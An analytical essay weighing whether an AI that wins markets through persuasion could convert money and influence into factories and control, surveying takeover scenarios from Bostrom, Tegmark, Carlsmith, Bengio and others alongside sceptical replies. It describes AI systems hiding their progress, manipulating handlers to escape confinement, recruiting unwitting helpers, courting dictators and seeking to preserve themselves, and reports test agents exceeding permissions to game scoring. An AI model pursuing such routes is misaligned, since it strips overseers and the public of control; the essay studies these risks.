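# Could an AI that dominates markets through persuasion reshape the physical world?

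## What is being asked, and the steps between an advertisement and a factory

One argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system good enough at persuading people could outsell its competitors and use the money to pay for factories, machines and workers, until the system (or whoever directs it) has power over the physical world as well as over what people buy. In the most extreme versions, the factories are on the moon. Critics reply that every stage is hard and that the path as a whole is speculative.

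Suppose a drinks company hands its marketing to an AI. The AI writes better advertisements than any agency, tests thousands of versions a day and learns which customers respond to which ones. Within a few years the company outsells every rival. It now has many customers and probably a lot of money, but so far the only change is in what people choose to drink. What would have to happen next for the AI to reshape the physical world?

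The answer depends on distinguishing four kinds of power. *Persuasion power* is the ability to change what people believe, buy or do through communication alone, and the AI in the example has plenty of it. *Market dominance* means holding so large a share of a market that rivals barely limit a company's prices or terms. The drinks company dominates the drinks market if its customers would stay after a price rise, but this gives it no special influence over the price of steel or electricity. *Physical capability* is the ability to get material things built, moved, run and repaired. *Control* is the ability to decide what an asset does even when owners, workers or governments object.

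### The five steps

Between the advertisement and the factory lie five steps, each of which needs something the step before it does not fully supply.

| Step | What it takes in | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | An audience, a channel that reaches it, something to offer | Purchases, signatures, votes, favours |
| Earn | Purchases, and a product that someone makes and delivers | Profit, in an account with a legal owner |
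| Buy and hire | Money, and people willing to sell or to work | Land, machines, materials, contracts, labour |
| Build | All of those, with energy, permits, know-how and time | A plant that runs, which is physical capability |
| Keep control | The running plant, and some hold over the people who could stop it | The power to decide what the plant does when others object |

Each row is a *conversion* of one kind of power into another, usually with losses. Suppose the drinks company sells $10 billion worth of drinks a year and keeps ten cents of every dollar after costs. That leaves $1 billion a year to spend, and its shareholders will want some of it. The company can also buy only what somebody is selling. If the new plant needs a large electrical transformer and every manufacturer is fully booked for three years, the transformer is the *bottleneck*, the scarcest input, and it limits how soon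 the plant can open no matter how much cash the company has.

The steps need not come in this order. A persuasive enough system might skip the money and talk a factory owner or a minister into doing what it wants. It could also use persuasion in the later steps, to recruit engineers or win over a planning committee. So a weak result for advertising would not settle the whole question, since selling drinks is only one use of persuasion. A strong result would not settle it either, because a person gives up far more by signing over a factory than by switching brands.

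### Owning a factory and controlling it

The last row of the table is easy to overlook because everyday speech doesn't separate owning a factory from controlling it. Suppose the drinks company buys a chemical plant, and the AI, which by now also handles purchasing and scheduling, orders the plant to switch to a different and more dangerous product. The operators can refuse to run the line, an inspector can close the site, and a court can freeze the company's accounts, leaving the company with an idle plant. Conversely, a contractor who alone holds the passwords to the plant's control software may be able to control the valves without owning any shares in the company.

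Know-how also separates an advertisement from a factory. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) observes that a factory lets its owner use the intellectual work of the people who built it, though that knowledge may not be explicit even to the owner. A buyer can therefore own a working factory and still depend on the people who know why it works.

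Grace also complains that writers on AI risk use "control" vaguely and seem to assume that one party's gain must be another's loss. This is a fair complaint, and the definition above only partly addresses it. Few human owners would fully meet that definition, since a functioning government that is determined to close a factory can generally do so. Control is a matter of degree, which depends on who could stop the plant, how quickly, and how much they would lose by doing so.

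### Who is acting

"An AI dominates the market" can describe three quite different situations.

In the most familiar scenario, a company uses AI to win a market. People choose the aims, sign the contracts and answer for the results. The company already has bank accounts, legal standing and staff, so every step up to and including building a factory is ordinary business, and the doubt is about scale. That leaves the old problem of how far a state can check a very large firm. Grace presses this point by restating the usual argument for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability, and their goals do not match those of humanity at large. They cause real trouble, but people have mostly kept it within bounds. Grace thinks anyone who expects worse from AI should explain what makes it different.

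One such account predates the objection. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Bostrom explicitly excluded corporations. He argued that although they can do things no individual could, they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect, and they do worse than one person at many things. This distinguishes a corporation from a superintelligence, but not from an AI that excels only at advertising, since that AI is not a superintelligence under the same definition either.

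A different case is an AI agent that acts within its owner's instructions. An *AI agent* is a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or making payments, over many steps. The owner might tell it to raise market share, lawfully and within a budget, and then leave it to work. Grace imagines AI systems that maximise Amazon's market share in roughly this way. In that scenario, everyone buys incredible amounts from Amazon and people wonder whether it is too much, but killing everybody never looks like the best strategy. Making and delivering all those goods would change the physical world a good deal, but the people who own Amazon would hold the power. Grace thinks it quite plausible that AI systems would receive no wages, and if the earnings go to the owners, the systems have much less chance to build up power of their own.

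The version that worries people most is an AI that pursues its own aims. Such an AI lacks nearly everything the company starts with. It has no account it can spend from without somebody's consent, and no legal standing to sign for a delivery of steel. For a company, control is the last problem, arising once there is a factory to argue over, but an AI with its own aims faces it much earlier because it must get the company's money spent as it wishes before it can buy anything. Grace notes that an AI that writes advertisements without pay might still slip in material that serves its own ends while meeting the brief. That would give it a little influence, but no money to spend.

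It can be hard to tell an obedient agent from one with its own aims. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 on agents that OpenAI had tested on computer-security tasks in July. About 700 of them had joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had gone far beyond what OpenAI allowed, apparently to do well at the task it had set them.

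### Where the extreme end point comes from

The idea of an AI that covers the earth with factories and then expands into space goes back to a thought experiment about paperclips, which Bostrom used twice in his 2003 paper. It first appears in a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions, one of which is that it need not have humanlike motives. Its highest goal might be to serve humanity, but it might equally be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and the machine would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom uses the example again when he weighs whether to hurry or delay the technology. In this version, a well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system. The machine starts to turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into facilities for making paperclips, and a factory on the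 moon would be an early, fairly small part of that expansion.

The example is meant to show that intelligence and goals are separate. A very clever machine would not necessarily decide that paperclips are pointless and take up something better. Bostrom argues that an agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If it wants X, turning itself into something that wants Y makes X less likely, so it has reason to stay as it is. He makes this argument about a friendly machine, but it works for any goal. Bostrom (2012) later named the broader claim the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

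People still argue over who thought of the example and what lesson to draw from it. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older reference page from an online forum, credits Bostrom. A later version of the entry, GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, attributes the first mention to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list. Many readers took the lesson to be that people might give a machine the wrong instruction. According to GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the machine one goal and its internal workings settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to them. The newer name, which refers to meaningless molecular squiggles, fits that reading better. The dispute matters less for the path from advertising to factories than it might seem, because both readings explain only why a machine might try to get factories,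 not how it would succeed.

Bostrom did not try to explain that in 2003. He called his paper a "cartoonish sketch", and its paperclip factories have no suppliers, building permits or payroll. A technology stands in for all of these. He expected a superintelligence to develop, and quickly, mature molecular manufacturing, which means building objects with control over the placing of individual molecules, and he listed self-reproducing space probes among its uses. Persuasion does come into the paper, but never as a way to earn money. The machine might persuade others to change their behaviour. Even on an isolated computer, with nothing but a text interface, it might talk its handlers into letting it out. (Bostrom went further into the means in later work, with a list of superpowers that such a machine might have.)

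If a machine could invent the assumed technology, molecular manufacturing, and get the first device built, it would hardly need customers, and its skill at advertising would matter little. Without such a technology, it would have to work through suppliers, staff and permits like anyone else, and the case that it could gain physical power would be only as strong as the evidence for each step.

LessWrong Wiki comes a little closer to the commercial route by suggesting that a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or begin to manufacture them. The entry then moves straight to an *intelligence explosion*, in which the machine repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds any human's. It also suggests that, without such an explosion, an early and not especially brilliant AI in a society that has already automated most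 of its work might take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick. Exceptional skill at persuasion could be such a trick. But people would already have built the automated factories for their own reasons, and the AI would only have to capture them.

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the Chinese Communist Party), Hanania tries to supply the missing steps. He is a political writer who calls himself a complete novice on AI and has low confidence in his essay. He offers two versions, one of them a farce that begins with the governor of California. In the more serious version, the AI first manipulates people just enough to avoid being switched off. It then gains control of the company that made it, and the company adds to its power whenever an opportunity comes up.

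Some people think persuasion and money would be enough. They expect that an AI far better than humans at influencing people would find sellers, staff and allies for whatever it could not do itself. Sceptics such as Hanania answer that each step is harder than the last, so an AI that understood its odds might settle for making its company more efficient. Others think an AI would not need to trick anyone, because companies and governments would willingly put AI systems in charge of physical things for profit or to keep up with rivals.

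## The case that persuasion and money are enough

People who defend this position expect the AI to persuade or hire people to do the physical work until machines can take over. Bostrom made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most later versions either build on his argument or try to reach the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom sees little point in rating a very capable machine on a human scale such as IQ, because even a score of 6,455 would give us no idea what it could do. He instead lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power, and says that a system good enough at one of them has the corresponding *superpower*. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives a short version of the list.

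| Superpower | What an AI could do with it | Whom it has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals against clever opposition | Its rivals |
| Social manipulation | Win human support, talk its way out of confinement, sway states and organisations | The people it wants to influence |
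| Hacking | Take over computers, money and infrastructure | Computer security experts |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and the means to settle space | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware | The rest of civilisation combined |

Bostrom requires the AI to exceed the rest of civilisation combined in only three of the six abilities: intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity. In strategy, manipulation and hacking, it has to be much better than the people it is up against. *Superintelligence 8* wrongly applies the first standard to all six.

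This makes the standard for social manipulation far lower than the one for economic productivity. An AI only has to outmatch a factory owner to persuade them. The economic superpower requires a greater capacity for productive work than everyone else combined, and a drinks company with $10 billion in sales is nowhere near that. An AI that met the economic standard could afford factories, but that doesn't explain how a system that is merely excellent at business would meet it.

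Bostrom argues that an AI can use one ability to acquire others. The most direct way is intelligence amplification, in which an AI that is good at improving AI systems gives itself the social skills or engineering knowledge it lacked. He therefore expects that an AI that starts as a brilliant programmer with no social skills would acquire them. An AI that is good at strategy might improve itself less directly, by getting human researchers to choose to work on making it smarter. By the same logic, a very persuasive AI could talk researchers into improving it, and a rich one could pay them. The drinks company's AI would not need to start out knowing how to build a chemical plant, as long as it could get somebody to turn it into a system that did.

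Bostrom makes this claim most confidently for an AI that faces no competition. It needs only some minimum set of abilities, because it has time to work out how to get the rest. If it has rivals with conflicting goals, its strength relative to theirs matters too, which is why he cares so much about how fast the first superintelligence would pull ahead.

He is also unsure whether an AI could have one superpower for long without the others. Building a machine with any of them seems to him about as hard as building one with general human-level intelligence. Even a specialised engineering AI might need to understand vague requests, cope with unexpected breakdowns and work out how to obtain materials. This helps his argument, because an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would probably be good at much else. But it also means that his argument does not cover an AI that is superb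 at advertising and ordinary at everything else, since such a system would not have the superpower.

### From software to human hands

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that learns to improve itself, and it becomes superintelligent before it tries to have much effect on the outside world. It then prepares in secret and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. While preparing, it can act outside the computer by hacking into robots and automated laboratories, persuading people to do physical tasks for it, or making money online and buying services and influence.

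Bostrom thinks a single helper would probably be enough. In a scenario he takes from Yudkowsky, an AI designs molecules that assemble themselves into a very simple machine, orders them from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks one person into combining them. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until it produces advanced nanotechnology. The persuasion involved is trivial, and Bostrom notes that people fall for such tricks every day. Almost all the difficulty lies in designing the molecules, so the scenario relies on the same technology as his 2003 paperclip example and adds only a way to get the first machine made.

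Persuasion has a far larger role in a passage from the preceding chapter, where Bostrom imagines a country or project so far ahead technologically that it could get other nations to disarm voluntarily by winning over most of their populations with an extremely well-designed advertising and propaganda campaign about global unity. He offers this as one way a huge lead would make it easier to take power, and says little about how such a campaign would work.

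The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts the assumption behind this argument, that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't run the lives of mice, and he suggests that a supercomputer may relate to humans in the same way.

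### The Omega Team

Bostrom leaves the commercial part of the path sketchy. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, fills in that part with a story. The Omega Team is a research group inside a technology company. Its colleagues think it is decades away from building an AI with general intelligence, and it hides from them how close it is. The team has trained its AI, Prometheus, to be extraordinarily good at programming better AI systems, but at first its social skills are far below a person's. The team directs Prometheus as a tool throughout the story, although it worries from the beginning that Prometheus might escape.

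The team switches Prometheus on at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By nightfall it has redesigned itself several times, and the team puts it to work earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks such as transcribing recordings. Every dollar spent on rented computers brings in more than two dollars in fees. The fees arrive after about eight hours and go straight back into more computing, so the team's money doubles three times a day. Before long the site starts to run short of tasks, and the team cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention.

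The team next wants to sell something valuable, purely digital and easy for a human to inspect, and settles on a media company that begins with animated films and series. It decides against trading on the stock market because new rules on derivatives limit what it could do there, and it expects better returns from products of its own. It also rejects computer games, although it estimates that Prometheus could use $1 million of computing to make a game that brings in $250 million in a week. A game has to run on customers' own machines, where code written by Prometheus might escape the team's control.

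The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. A month after the launch the company takes in $10 million a day, after two months it has overtaken Netflix, and after three it earns over $100 million a day. That is more than $36 billion a year, or more than 200 million episodes sold every day at 49 cents each.

Heavy advertising helps the company grow, but its advantage starts with the product. Many viewers find its shows cleverer than Hollywood's most expensive productions, and the shows are cheaper to watch. Because an episode costs almost nothing to make, the team can afford far more promotion than a normal studio could. Good press coverage and word of mouth then bring in more viewers. So even in a story written to show how an AI could conquer the world, advertising does not turn an ordinary product into a dominant business.

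The team then spends the money on physical things. It hires engineers to build large computer facilities around the world from Prometheus's blueprints, using parts that anyone can buy. The builders and operators think they work for an ordinary cloud-computing business. Elsewhere, the team employs first-rate scientists and engineers and gives them research reports that Prometheus wrote, which they believe came from colleagues at other sites. These researchers test the ideas, learn to apply them, and use their existing machines to build better ones. Within two years they are making the best computer hardware in the world, which the team keeps for Prometheus.

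Meanwhile, companies that the team secretly controls bring out better batteries, cheap and efficient solar panels, new drugs and many kinds of robot. Over the following years, the robots replace most workers in manufacturing, construction, mining, farming and several other industries. The companies spend part of their profits hiring people for community projects, often the same people who lost their jobs, and make local politicians who support the projects look good. Tegmark explains that this works because the poorest half of the world's population had been earning only about 4% of global income, so the companies can win a lot of goodwill and many votes with a modest share of their profits.

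The team starts mass persuasion surprisingly late. Within a year of the first launch, it adds free news channels with no advertising, which lose money by design and pay for excellent local reporting. For about another year, the team uses the channels mainly to build trust. It then begins using them to promote a political programme, and adds sequences of videos to its online courses, each of which shifts viewers' opinions a little and makes them want to watch the next. The programme includes tax cuts, lower military spending, free trade and open borders, most of which weaken national governments. Parties that support it win landslide victories in country after country. An alliance of the team's companies ends up with a larger budget than all governments combined, and coups or uprisings remove the few rulers who hold out.

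Tegmark has the team start with digital products to avoid slow manufacturing, so it becomes very rich before it has to build anything. He then has humans do the building, because the team is afraid to let Prometheus control automated construction directly. The bottleneck is then how quickly people can understand and carry out the AI's plans. The team's money at first doubles every eight hours, while the new hardware takes up to two years.

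Two years is still very fast, and the story depends on Prometheus being right nearly every time. Tegmark says that normal research takes years because of trial and error, and that the team avoids this because Prometheus has already worked out the next steps. Without that assumption, the hired scientists would be doing ordinary research with an unusually large budget. The story also gives Prometheus no comparable competitor. The team believes that powerful governments would do almost anything to stop it or steal its code if they found out, so the plan depends on nobody important finding out for years. The story is useful for showing a possible order of events in which each stage pays for the next, but it gives no reason to think that any stage would go so smoothly.

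### Arguments that need less than a perfect inventor

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tries to avoid the most dramatic of these assumptions. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as persuasion, business strategy or science. These systems need not be better at everything or improve themselves explosively, and there may be many of them, with none in charge of the rest.

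Carlsmith describes ways such a system might gain power against its developers' intentions. It could get money by selling goods and services, investing, stealing or gaining a hold over somebody wealthy. It could get people to work for it through pay, promises, persuasion or threats. With wider social influence, it might shift political debate, back particular candidates or companies, and steer technology towards machinery it could use. Carlsmith thinks its main route to power could be largely peaceful and depend on supplying things people want to buy, which is close to what the drinks company does.

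Other things being equal, Carlsmith argues, an AI would find it easier to control a factory, laboratory or power grid that runs on software than one that needs human workers. If the drinks company's bottling plant employs forty operators, an AI that wants to misuse the plant has to pay or deceive forty people, but if the plant is automated, the AI may have to deal only with a computer system. General-purpose robots and fast, flexible manufacturing would matter most, since they would let the AI make many other things. Carlsmith expects that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time such AI systems exist.

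Carlsmith qualifies this argument. How much money an AI could control would depend on where it started, how capable it was and how much competition it faced. An AI that outperformed the best individual workers would not necessarily outperform the best human organisations, which would have good technology and perhaps trustworthy AI systems of their own. Manufacturing needs visible equipment, and a computer chip factory costs billions of dollars. People might well notice an attempt to gain power and stop it. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Those figures depend on a chain of six premises, starting with whether anyone manages to build such systems, so they are not estimates of the chance that an AI with money could turn it into physical power.

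Readers of *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about how much an AI could achieve with money alone. One worried about an AI that only traded shares but came to own trillions of dollars' worth of assets. Another replied that the world would shut its electronic stock markets before it let a single trader become so dominant. The first reader's worry is still partly justified, because the AI or its owner might spend the money before anyone acted. But the reply is right that money has limits, since a balance of a trillion dollars is useful only while banks, courts and sellers continue to honour it. A third reader was more concerned about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

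### Why persuading a few people might do

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for why an AI would rely on people. It argues that until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans, a rogue AI would need humans to act for it in the physical world. It would also need human industry to supply its electricity and hardware. If it wiped out or badly disrupted that industry too early, it would destroy its own means of survival.

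They do not find this dependence very reassuring. An AI that wanted to preserve itself would have a reason to stop depending on people, because those who supply its electricity can also cut it off. In the meantime it could pay individuals and companies, influence leaders and public opinion, and push for policies that suited it, such as more data centres, less regulation and faster progress in robotics. It would not need a body for any of this. Bengio and colleagues point out that the head of an organisation could already do the whole job remotely.

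The AI might not need to persuade millions of people either. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, it is enough to influence the leaders, who direct everyone below them. A dictator might help a rogue AI in return for new technology or a political advantage over rivals. Winning over that one person would shorten the five steps considerably, because someone who already commands mines, factories and an army can supply physical capability that a business would take decades to buy.

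Bengio and colleagues have in mind persuasion far stronger than ordinary salesmanship. They compare it to the influence of an intelligent adult who can get a child to act against the child's own interests by knowing more, reasoning better and ignoring moral limits. The comparison illustrates the size of the gap they fear, but it isn't evidence that an AI could have such an advantage over an experienced politician surrounded by advisers, and experiments on AI persuasion have mostly involved smaller requests. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that some people are hard to persuade, and that a failed attempt may reveal part of the AI's plan. A dictator who agrees can later change his mind, or lose power to someone who never made the deal.

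### Numbers instead of genius

Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* does not depend on superhuman persuasion. He argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities would be enough to create a civilisation-scale problem if they were at least as numerous as people and were trying to take power away from humanity. In an overview of his AI writing on his blog, Cold Takes, he includes the ability to persuade and manipulate people among the skills that matter, but singles out quick copying as the crucial one.

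An AI company with enough computers could copy one good negotiator a thousand times, whereas a human company would have to find, hire and train a thousand people. Each copy could deal with a different supplier, official or bank, and none would have to be unusually charming. The number of copies would be limited by chips and electricity, which somebody has to manufacture and supply, so copying would make the early steps easier without removing the need for physical goods. Karnofsky's claim is about what such a population of AI systems could do if, for whatever reason, they were aiming to defeat humanity.

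Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less guarded in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims that nobody chose for it, and that humanity would lose the conflict that followed. The book includes a story about an AI that uses money and human helpers until it can manage without them. But they do not rest their case on its details, because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route. A beginner playing a champion chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

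Bengio and colleagues also use the chess comparison to explain why people could not foresee exactly how a hostile superintelligence would win. This is a fair answer to critics who demand a complete plan, because someone much cleverer might find a step they had missed. But chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI without money, staff or factories would start with hardly any resources. Defenders can reply that a persuasive enough AI could recruit people from the other side, so the argument again depends on how persuasive an AI could become and what people would give up for it.

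### The premises they share

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, gives as the key premise that an early superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to take control of any resources on earth, including humans. Carlsmith would not claim that much, and Tegmark's story does not require an AI with its own goals, but all these writers rely on some version of the same few assumptions.

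These arguments depend on the AI having a large advantage over anyone who might resist, either in quality, as with Prometheus, or in numbers, as with Karnofsky's copies. They also depend on the AI being able to use money, influence and technical skill to gain more of each other, efficiently enough that its gains compound before rivals catch up. If most of the value were lost in each exchange, as when a transformer is out of stock and no amount of money can buy one, the process would slow to the pace of ordinary business.

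The case also assumes that enough people would cooperate without understanding or caring what they were helping with, as the Omega Team's builders, Bostrom's lone accomplice and Bengio's dictator do. The AI then has to stop depending on these helpers, or at least reach the point where they can't block its plans, once robots, automated factories or some more exotic technology can replace them. Finally, the people who would object have to notice too late, or be too weak or divided to act.

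The assumption about cooperation is the easiest to accept, because people already work for companies whose owners and plans they know little about. The assumption that opponents would react too late has much less support. The Omega Team's opponents fail in Tegmark's story, but the story is fiction, and nobody has yet seen how a real government would respond to an AI buying up its industry.

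## The case that the path is speculative

Many sceptics accept that AI may become much cleverer than people, but doubt that this would give it control of factories. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and divides its argument into three claims: people are on course to build superhuman AI, such systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure they use it well. Lee takes the first claim seriously and agrees that developers can't reliably design a model to share human values. He thinks the claim about physical power is the weakest.

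Another review of the same book, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, calls that claim the strongest. The reviewers disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. The second review assumes an AI that can carry out long-term plans and do anything any human has ever done, which presumably includes running a mining company. Lee doubts that superhuman intelligence would give a machine such abilities.

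### Intelligence and power

Besides his comparison of the elephant and the mouse, Davis (2014) objects in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that Bostrom's machine has essentially no limits, since it can outwit the united efforts of eight billion people simply by being superintelligent. Davis doubts that making a humanlike machine bigger and faster would achieve this. A machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, as long as its owner is willing to wait ten times as long.

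The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that humans are far from all-powerful but still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and that an AI would need only that kind of advantage over humans. Speed might provide it, since AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI compares this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with any modern knowledge and technology they wanted, which might well let them dominate that world.

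In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that takes AI risk seriously, José Luis Ricón writes that an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. He thinks the danger comes from putting one in a society like ours, where it can rent computers more or less anonymously and pass itself off as a person online. MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a discovery requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than the speed of thought, and people would find it easier to monitor the AI's progress.

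Lee notes that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped create the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments enriched the uranium and intercepted the messages, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge. This is good evidence that scientific genius doesn't automatically bring power. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because Roosevelt and Churchill were outstanding persuaders, and the scientists weren't trying to take over.

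Part of the dispute is about how to define intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as the ability to predict and steer the world, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this merges understanding with acting. The drinks company's AI might predict exactly how a chemical plant would run and still fail to get planning permission for it. If intelligence includes steering, the claim that it brings power is true by definition, but then nobody can call an AI superintelligent until they know it can get the plant built. MIRI accepts that the claim is trivial under that definition and prefers to ask how much particular abilities, such as programming, would improve one another.

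The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world slowly, as earlier inventions did. They prefer to analyse power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence, and they expect AI to run into limits in persuasion too. A group of forecasters replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that comparisons of intelligence are still useful at the extremes. They wrote that nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew, and it would be hard to predict what either Mozart or the shrew would do without knowing that. This is a good defence of the word "intelligence", but it doesn't establish how much power an AI would gain over people who already have land, machines and armies.

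In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama argues that a lack of intelligence isn't what limits economic growth today. He describes an AI engineer who suggested that advanced AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices. He says a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

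That last claim is too strong. Apart from the gangs, most of these obstacles are people who might change their minds, and AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. But the residents and workers would lose something, so the AI would probably have to compensate them as well as persuade them. An AI that wants a factory also has an easier task than a city that wants water, because it can look for a place where few people object.

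### What thinking cannot speed up

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things for its own purposes. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that turn air into wood, and think an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build its own version. If they are right, an AI would not have to slowly buy most of the land and machinery it would otherwise need.

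In Understanding AI, Lee sees a tension between this and an earlier part of the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that some processes, such as evolution, are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, however clever. Lee agrees, and thinks the same applies to living organisms, wars and elections. A very intelligent machine could propose better experiments, but somebody would still have to carry them out, and the results would still be surprising.

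Fukuyama makes the same point about manufacturing, where designers try something, watch it fail and change it. He thinks people expect too much because the recent technology giants mostly sell software, which a company can supply to a billion users without making a physical object for each one. Manufacturers also benefit from growing, but the benefits run out much sooner.

The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale. Suppose, for illustration, that its engineers spent six of those years thinking and nine building and testing. A machine that thought a million times faster would finish the thinking in about three minutes, but the project would still take nine years. To finish much sooner, the machine would also have to shorten the building and testing, perhaps by needing fewer prototypes or testing several at once.

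Lee had a similar argument with readers of Understanding AI after an earlier article. He said that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much faster than people, but someone would still have to build and test it. One reader replied that, in principle, enough computing power could simulate the launch. Lee answered that every simulation simplifies the world, and only a physical test shows whether it has left out something important. He added that a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specifications. A reader responded that engineers use past data and simulations to build skyscrapers that stand the first time, even when the design is new.

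The skyscraper example is a good reply where the technology is familiar. If the drinks company wants another bottling plant, its AI doesn't have to discover anything, and the delays come from construction and suppliers. Lee's rocket is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because their AI gets ahead by inventing things that nobody has built.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the harm mistakes can do also limits how fast AI improves. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let unreliable cars practise on millions of streets. Societies also limit experiments on people and economies, so an AI may be unable to learn quickly how they would react to something new.

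AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, sometimes with only ten or twenty hours of practice. So the two decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from experience, and a better learner might need far less practice. An efficient learner could also learn how people think from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. That would help with persuasion more than with factories, since a conversation provides feedback in seconds. AI Futures Project admits that industry has more barriers, especially if companies have to build robots and refit factories, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

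Even an AI that rewrites itself may have to learn some things slowly. In his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, Maciej Cegłowski includes among the idea's premises that such an AI can move into its new design without relearning everything at a human pace.

In Nintil, Ricón assumes that nearly all these limits hold, to see what danger remains. He assumes that nanotechnology never gets beyond what biology can already do, that no new discovery gives the AI a great advantage, and that it can't manipulate people better than the best human con artist. The AI can do any mental task about a hundred times faster than a person and plans better, and Ricón still finds plenty of risk. But he also gives it the goal of making the earth uninhabitable and assumes that all safety research has failed. Wrecking an economy is easier than running one, so his result supports worry about human survival more than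 it supports the claim that an AI could build and keep an industry.

### Five steps at 80%

Even someone who finds every step fairly likely can reasonably doubt the whole path. Suppose each of the five steps (persuade, earn, buy and hire, build, keep control) has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% per step it would be about 77%, and at 50% about 3%.

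These percentages are made up, and this kind of calculation is easy to abuse. If a critic splits each step in two and gives every half 80%, the total falls to about 11%, even though the steps themselves are no harder. Each half would need about 89% to match the original estimate. People also easily forget that each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded. An AI that has already built the world's richest company has shown that it can handle customers and competitors, so it should have a better chance of hiring good engineers than an AI we know nothing about.

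Defenders can also say that the AI doesn't need this particular path. It might build a business, win over a dictator who already has factories, or take over plants that people have automated for their own reasons. If each route has a 33% chance of working and the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.67³, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one works is about 70%.

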